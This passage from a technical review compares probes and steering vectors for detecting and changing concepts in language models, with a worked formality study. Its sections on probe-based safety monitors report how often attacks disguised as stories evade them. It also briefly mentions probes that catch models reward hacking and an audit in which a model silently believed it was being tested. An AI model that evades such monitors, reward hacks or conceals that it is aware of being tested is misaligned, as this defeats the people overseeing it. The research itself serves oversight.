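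### Predicting where steering will work

Calculating sensitivities takes many passes through the model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that needs less compute, based on the logit lens. It takes the activation at some layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to find the most probable token. A concept's accessibility score at that layer is the share of prompts for which this token is the right answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of".

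Billa also trains a small nonlinear network to correct the activation before the same readout, and distinguishes three cases:

- If even the trained network can't recover the answer, the concept is absent at that layer, and no steering method should work there.
- If the network succeeds but the direct readout fails, the concept is present but not aligned with the output. Billa expects the mean difference to fail, though other methods might work.
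- If the direct readout succeeds, the concept is aligned with the output, and the mean difference should work.

In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the trained network recovered 88 per cent of the arithmetic answers at layer 18, where the accessibility score was zero. The score was 0.69 at layer 23.

To test the predictions, Billa used the mean difference to steer models towards a particular answer and measured how much that answer's probability rose. In five models, a concept's highest accessibility score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. For individual concepts, the correlation across the layers of a single model was 0.63 to 0.92.

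Many concepts had an accessibility score and a steering effect both close to zero, which raises the correlation between the two. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or more in three others. Accessibility and steering effects also both tend to rise towards the end of the network, which raises the correlation across layers. After Billa controlled for depth, the pooled correlation across layers of Gemma-2-2B was 0.51. Steering at the layer with the highest score was nearly as good as steering at the best layer for four of five types of question, but for geography it had only 0.1 per cent of the best layer's effect.

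Parity (whether a number is odd or even) and gender were exceptions. Parity had a moderate score of 0.27 but almost no steering effect. When Billa put the steering vector through the output matrix, "odd" ranked only 13,440th among the tokens, so the vector had poor alignment in Shafran and Geva's sense. Gender had a score of 0.50, but steering barely affected it either. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But responsiveness is close to its maximum at 0.4, so low capacity or alignment seems more likely, unless the average combines prompts where "she" was almost certain with others where it was almost impossible.

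The line between absent and present concepts is also uncertain. The trained network answered all the geography prompts correctly, while Gemma-2-2B answered only 60 per cent correctly. The model may contain more information than its answers reveal, for example because it begins its answer with a different word. But the network has about 2.4 million trained parameters and may itself have learned part of the task, which a control task could test.

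A logistic regression probe in the same study was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. As in Sadeghi and Becker's work, probe accuracy was a poor guide to which layer to steer. Billa's main tests all have one-word answers, so they don't rule out useful steering in the middle of a network. Scherbakov and colleagues changed the outlook of a whole social-media post by steering Llama 3.1 8B at layer 14 of 32. A direction added there can influence many later words through the remaining layers, and the direct readout leaves out that influence.

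### Checking one tool with another

A steering experiment can show that the model uses a direction only if it measures something other than the score of a probe for that direction. Adding (2, 0) to a film review's activation raises the score of the probe (1, −1) by 2, whatever the model then writes. A probe at a later layer will usually respond too, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward.

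Raimondi and Gabbrielli's main steering result has this weakness. They subtracted the mean activation for questions at another level from the mean for "create" questions, then added the difference to the activations. They measured the effect with a probe, and the level it predicted from the steered activations rose by about 1 to 1.5. They acknowledge that this is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a causal role. They also looked at samples of the output, because they knew of no reliable classifier for the level of generated text.

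Some samples from early layers became more analytical. At layer 20, however, the probe still indicated a higher level when the model wrote "graph graph interpretation interpretation is important important", so its score couldn't distinguish better reasoning from broken text.

Gangloff avoided the direct form of this circularity by running the finished steered text through the model again without the vector, so the vector could raise the readout only by changing the text. A second language model also compared each steered text with an unsteered one, in random order, and judged which was more about the concept. To calibrate both measures, Gangloff inserted a sentence relevant to the concept into unsteered text.

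| Change | Readout, standard deviations | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted sentence | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Steering | +0.21 | +0.00 to +0.01 |

Steering moved the readout more than the inserted sentence did, but the judge found almost no difference. The judge could clearly detect a relevant sentence, so the readout must have responded to some other feature of the steered text. If Gangloff had reported only the readout, the vectors would have looked effective.

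The remedy is to measure the output with something that wasn't used to build the vector, such as human ratings, a separate judge or the probability of specified words. Random vectors of the same length are also a useful control. When Gangloff subtracted concept vectors, the judge's preference fell by 0.18, but random directions lowered it by 0.11.

### Choosing where to steer

Researchers have also used probe accuracy to choose which parts of a model to steer. A common method is to train a probe on the output of every attention head and steer the heads with the most accurate probes. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) instead choose heads by their effect on a whole response.

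For example, they ask a model "What is truth?", once with an instruction to answer in prose and once with an instruction to answer in verse, and keep both answers. They then run the prose prompt again but replace one head's output with its value from the verse prompt. If this makes the verse answer more probable relative to the prose answer, the head helps pass on the style instruction. They score every head this way and steer the highest-scoring ones. A faster version estimates the scores from gradients.

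The experiments compared choosing heads by generative causal mediation, by probe accuracy and at random, in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and on three tasks. One task was to make feedback on a poem less flattering when the user had said they loved the poem. A response counted as a success only if a language model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all models, tasks and steering methods, the success rate was 40 per cent for both generative causal mediation and its faster version, 34 per cent for probe accuracy and 27 per cent for random heads.

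The method of steering made a large difference, as the success rates for verse show:

| Model and steering method | Causal mediation | Probe accuracy | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, add the mean difference | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| OLMo-13B, add the mean difference | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| SOLAR-10.7B, add the mean difference | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen-14B, replace with the verse average | 20% | 45% | 10% |
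| OLMo-13B, replace with the verse average | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B, replace with the verse average | 13% | 33% | 5% |

Adding the mean difference to heads with accurate probes worked hardly better than adding it to random heads. Replacing each head's output with a multiple of its average for verse prompts worked much better at the heads with accurate probes in two models. Whether probe accuracy helps in choosing heads can therefore depend on the intervention.

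These rates are averages over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of them poor, so a researcher who tunes both could do much better with any of the methods. The tests also used the same 50 prompts per task that were used to select the heads. With new prompts, the success rate for verse ranged from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, depending on the model. For some goals, it hardly matters which heads are steered. On the original feedback prompts, steering a random 3 per cent of Qwen's heads could succeed every time.

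### When presence is enough

A monitor, such as one that flags false statements, needs a signal that reliably accompanies what it is meant to detect, whether or not the model uses that signal to choose its words. Requiring that the model use the signal can make the monitor worse, since Shafran and Geva's ordinary probes made fewer errors than their causal probes. Information that doesn't affect the answer may be the most valuable kind, because a monitor that reads only the output will miss the problem when the model asserts something its activations reveal to be false.

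A direction that has no effect on the answer to one prompt may affect the answer to another, because capacity and alignment depend on the context. Someone who wants to keep a private attribute, such as a writer's gender, out of activations they share should remove it even if the model never uses it, because a probe could still read it.

A monitor's high accuracy may still come from a correlated cue. The emotion probe of Sofroniew and colleagues worked on held-out conversations, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotion. If the model doesn't use the monitored signal, later training could also erase or move it without making the model worse at its task. The monitor should therefore be tested on new kinds of text and after every update to the model.

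## Which tool to choose for which research question

The choice of tool depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. The table gives a starting point for five common questions.

| Research question | Tool to prefer | Number to report | Control to run | Conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where in the network, or at which denoising step, does a concept change the state? | Contextual concept vector for each layer or step | Length of the vector relative to a typical activation; cosine of each displacement with the average of the others | Pairs of paraphrases that do not differ in the concept | The layer with the largest change is the best place to steer |
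| Is information about the concept present? | Regularised linear probe | AUROC on new contexts | Classifier that sees only the text; control task | The model uses the information |
| How can we flag the concept during use? | Probe, with a language model to review doubtful cases | Share of cases caught and share of harmless cases flagged, at one fixed threshold | Long texts, new kinds of text and harmless look-alikes | The error rates will stay the same when the texts or the model change |
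| How can we change the output? | A prompt, then the mean difference or a trained steering vector | Change in an independent rating at a fixed side effect | Random directions with the same side effect | The vector is the model's representation of the concept |
| Does the model rely on the concept? | Changes to the concept in the input, combined with steering or removal of its direction | Change in the model's answer | Random directions; a second vector from other data | The concept plays no part, if the answer stays the same |

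The first row uses relative length because activations usually grow from layer to layer. Without this correction, late layers would seem to respond most to almost any concept.

### Is the information present?

With few examples and thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier, or probe, can separate almost any two groups of text. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses 48 prompts and, in one model, 4,096 dimensions. It therefore also trains "null probes" on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food against technology and geography against music. If the null probes are as accurate as the main probe, the main probe's accuracy shows only that its two groups of prompts differ in some way. A control task, which uses random labels, tests how much the probe can memorise.

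A probe can also beat always guessing the most common label without doing much better than a baseline that uses features of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether the model would answer questions correctly. For questions about the period before the model's training cutoff, the probes did better than always guessing the most common outcome, but most of that advantage disappeared when they were compared with the prompt-feature baseline.

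### Probes as monitors

A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it takes little extra compute to run. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the monitored model's size, while adding almost no computation.

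*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed error rates. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the percentages in the table come from research test sets, not live traffic.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
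|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Linear probe, highest smoothed score | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The long prompts contain up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. Averaging the probe's scores over all of them dilutes the signal from a short harmful request, so the probe misses nearly every attack. Taking the highest score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely, because any one of so many tokens can trigger one. The windowed probe computes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and then takes the highest average. It handled long prompts well although it was trained only on short ones.

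The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. When Kramár and colleagues used it for the clear cases and sent the other 8 per cent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Neither detector is robust to deliberate evasion. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42 per cent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent.

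Anthropic combines probes and language models in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with a linear probe and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system needs about a fortieth of the computation of a language-model classifier that checks every exchange. In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so these figures are not false-alarm rates.

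*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The monitor has only about 350,000 parameters, but it is nonlinear and carries information forward from earlier tokens. Its training data contained more than a million labelled passages from conversations and agents' work.

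On held-out data, the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages and raised at least one alarm in 5.4 per cent of harmless conversations. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 1 per cent of harmless conversations but caught only 65 per cent of harmful passages. At the looser threshold, the monitor flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The test may be easier than real use, because a language model supplied the labels and the researchers left out passages on which its answers conflicted.

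With 64 simultaneous users, running the monitor on the same four processors as Beam reduced output by 4.8 per cent. Moving the monitor to its own fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6 per cent, but lowered output per processor by about 20 per cent.

The type of label used in training also affects what a monitor detects well. Monitors that Alfano and colleagues trained with a single label for each conversation became slightly better at recognising harmful conversations but much worse at finding the harmful passages in them. A monitor that has to interrupt a model at the right moment therefore needs to be trained with labels for individual passages.

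A monitor with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 93 per cent of those but flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It raises 93 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 55 is correct. This is why deployed systems usually pass a probe's alarms to a slower check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring in which probes are followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human responders. Probes can also detect a model's own misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that identify in real time when a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

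A researcher also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. If they set it at the highest score among m independent harmless examples, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds α is

(1 − α)^m

Being 95 per cent sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent takes 59 harmless examples, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. A limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. This calculation assumes that texts in use resemble the examples. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold chosen with 100 harmless examples to keep false alarms below 10 per cent flagged 18.7 per cent of harmless cases. A threshold chosen for a 5 per cent limit flagged none of them, so small calibration sets can produce false-alarm rates above or below the intended limit.

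### Scoring a change in the output

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example of how to design steering experiments. It compares several interpretability methods by how well each can insert a topic into a model's text without making the text worse. The ten topics included coffee, chess and yoga. The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", so that a good continuation could mention any of the topics.

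The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that contain the target word or phrase. A language model rated coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94. Edit size is measured relative to the original activation so that methods with different internal scales can be compared.

The probes and steering vectors came from 200 pairs of sentences. With the logit lens, which turns an activation into token scores, the score of a word such as "coffee" was raised and the scores were converted back into an activation. The tuned lens works the same way but adds a trained correction.

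The probes classified every training and test sentence correctly, but changing the text with the probes or steering vectors took much larger edits than with the lenses. When the text stayed about as coherent as ordinary output, edits with the logit lens succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and edits with the tuned lens about 60 per cent. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the edits, which is consistent with the results in AxBench.

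The success measure favours the lenses, because they promote individual words and the test checks for those words. The lenses are harder to use for concepts without an obvious word. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, couldn't use the logit lens to make a model answer in French. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The design is still good, because plotting coherence against success shows whether a method succeeds more because it is better or only because it changes the model's activations more strongly.

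### Auditing what a decision depends on

A steering vector can also be a measuring instrument. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use one to test whether a model's decisions depend on something they shouldn't, such as an applicant's gender. Their procedure has six steps, shown here for credit scoring:

1. Describe the setting: a bank asks a model whether a loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk.
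2. State the requirement: the applicant's gender should not affect the prediction.
3. Write the test cases. The study used 1,000 real applicant profiles and set the stated gender to "unknown".
4. Compute a gender vector from other text, here sentences that reflect gender stereotypes.
5. Steer the model from masculine to feminine on every profile and record the predictions.
6. Compare the resulting sensitivity score with a limit set for the audit.

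In the fifth step, the researchers first move each activation to a neutral point, then push it:

h′ = h − ρ·u + λ·v

Here v is the gender vector, u is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far the activation already lies from a neutral average along u. The strength λ runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the predictions against λ. If the predicted chance of bad credit were 45 per cent at λ = −1, 40 per cent at 0 and 35 per cent at 1, the score would be −5 percentage points.

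The usual audit changes only the input. The table compares both approaches for credit scoring, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rates women as bad risks less often than men. The "names" column uses only first names that are almost exclusively male or female.

| Model | Gender stated | Names | First steering vector | Second steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
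| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

Stating the applicant's gender hardly affected Llama's predictions, but strongly gendered names did, as steering had predicted. In Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, steering and gendered names shifted predictions in the same direction, opposite to the shift from stated gender. Both approaches found little bias in university admissions and medical questions, so the audit doesn't find bias everywhere.

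The size of the score is less reliable than its sign. A slope depends on how much steering counts as one unit, so it isn't directly comparable with a difference between groups. When the test included names up to 10 per cent mixed in gender, Llama's difference shrank from −4.3 to −1.3, so the close match with steering holds only for the most gendered names. In a task about criminal convictions, two race vectors from different data gave the legal model Saul-7B scores of 19.7 and 4.6, which the researchers attribute to differences in layer and scaling. Stating the defendant's race changed the conviction rate by 14.7 points in the opposite direction. A single score therefore can't capture every way a model might respond to race.

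Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering disturbed the legitimate parts of the decision. A first-order Sobol' index measures the share of the variation in predictions that one input variable explains by itself:

S = variance of the average prediction across the variable's values / total variance of the predictions

For Llama, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any change to gender and 0.34 with steering. Across the five most important variables in each model, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. Steering with the gender vector evidently left the role of the financial information largely unchanged. An auditor could also steer with random vectors of the same length as the gender vector, to learn how large a slope steering in any direction would produce.

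### When none of the three is best

A prompt is the first choice for changing a model's output. It requires no matched pairs or access to activations, and in AxBench, prompting steered better than nearly all the vector methods. Vectors are more useful when the researcher wants to control the strength of the change continuously or measure sensitivity, as in the credit audit.

For detection, the text itself may be enough. A language detector can identify French without looking inside the model. Language models can also beat probes at harder judgements. All three language-model classifiers compared with the monitor for Beam did better on isolated requests at low false alarm rates, though the monitor was better at finding harmful passages in long conversations.

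All three tools require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for needs a method that proposes concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description is a hypothesis, and matched pairs and a probe are a good way to test it.

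### A study of formality from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know where formality changes the state of Llama 3.1 8B, whether a probe can detect formality and whether a vector can change it. They begin with pairs such as "I would appreciate receiving the report by Friday" and "Can you get me the report by Friday?" Both sentences have eight words and make the same request, but only the casual one is a question. In other pairs, only the formal sentence should be a question, so that questions are equally common on both sides. Some formal texts should be curt and some casual ones warm, or the vector will partly represent politeness. Human raters then pick the more formal text in each pair, and the researcher drops any pair on which they disagree.

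The researcher writes 500 pairs in four genres, such as emails, reviews, instructions and complaints, and 100 more in a fifth, news reports. They use 300 of the 500 to build the vectors and the probe, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test. They use all the news reports only in the final test. Both texts in a pair always go into the same group.

For each of the 32 layers, the researcher averages the activations over each text and subtracts the casual average from the formal one. This gives 300 displacements per layer, more than the 128 stories per side that gave fairly stable vectors for other concepts. If the displacements were unrelated, their average would be only about 6 per cent as long as a single displacement, so a much longer average indicates a shared effect. Pairs of equally formal paraphrases show how much of that effect comes from rewording alone. The researcher plots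 the relative length of the average by layer and reports how well the average matches the displacements in each genre.

Next, they fit a linear probe at each layer and use the 100 pairs set aside for settings to choose the layer and the amount of regularisation. They then compare the probe's final AUROCs, one for the familiar genres and one for news, with those of the mean difference and of a classifier that uses only word frequencies. If the word-frequency classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may only have learned that "appreciate" is a formal word.

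For steering, the researcher compares the mean difference, the probe direction and 20 random directions. Flipping the sign of each displacement at random before averaging is a good way to make a random direction, because it largely cancels formality but keeps other typical differences between texts. The researcher chooses the steering layer by testing steering on practice prompts, not by the probe's accuracy.

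Each direction's strength is set so that all of them change next-token predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Formality affects word choice in almost all text, so part of this change is the intended effect rather than a side effect. Accuracy on factual questions provides a second check.

The steered model then answers 400 prompts that don't specify a style, such as a request to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved. A different language model acts as the judge, without seeing the probe's score. It compares each steered answer with an unsteered one, shown in random order, and picks the more formal. It also rates both for coherence and relevance, and people check a sample of its decisions. With 400 prompts, the share of steered answers it prefers has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the mean difference worked no better than a random direction, it would have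 a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 random directions. The same judge should rate answers to prompts that simply ask for formal language.

A last experiment tests whether the model relies on the formality direction. The researcher sends the model formal and casual versions of the same request and measures whether its answers match the user's style. If they do, and the model relies on the direction, removing it from the activations on the request should shrink the difference between the answers more than removing a random direction does.

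### How to interpret the results

A probe can detect a concept even when steering along the probe's direction has no measurable effect. Suppose a formality probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on new contexts, but the judge finds steered answers no more formal than those from random directions. Formality is still present at that layer, and the probe can monitor it. Steering may have failed because later layers don't use the direction, or because the probe mainly subtracts noise, in which case steering with the mean difference could still work. The model may also already answer the prompts formally almost every time, which leaves little room for an increase. The researcher should therefore also steer towards casual language and try other layers before concluding that the direction has no effect.

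**Steers well but detects poorly.** Suppose the judge prefers the steered answers 80 per cent of the time, but the steering vector detects formality with an AUROC of only 0.62. If a trained probe at the same layer reaches 0.95, the activations contain the information, but other variation along the steering vector obscures it. The researcher should then use the probe to detect formality and the vector to steer. If no probe does well, formal text may not move the activations along the vector, and the vector could simply make words such as "regarding" more likely. Comparing the vector with the activation differences between new pairs of formal and informal texts would help to distinguish these explanations. Even if the directions differ, the vector may still be a practical way to make answers more formal.

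A concept's effect on the model's state may vary by context. For example, the displacements for formality might agree well within emails and within news reports but have a cosine of only 0.1 between the two genres. A high AUROC on emails would then be weak evidence of a high AUROC on news. The researcher should first check the pairs, because "formal" may have meant polite in the emails and impersonal in the news reports. If raters confirm that the texts differ in the same way, the researcher can build a separate vector for news from additional pairs and compare it with the email vector on new news prompts, with both vectors set to strengths that cause equal side effects. If the news vector steers better, the difference between genres matters for the output, and one average vector is a poor summary. If both steer equally well, the model may respond to formality in a similar way in both genres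 even though formal text shifts its state differently in each.
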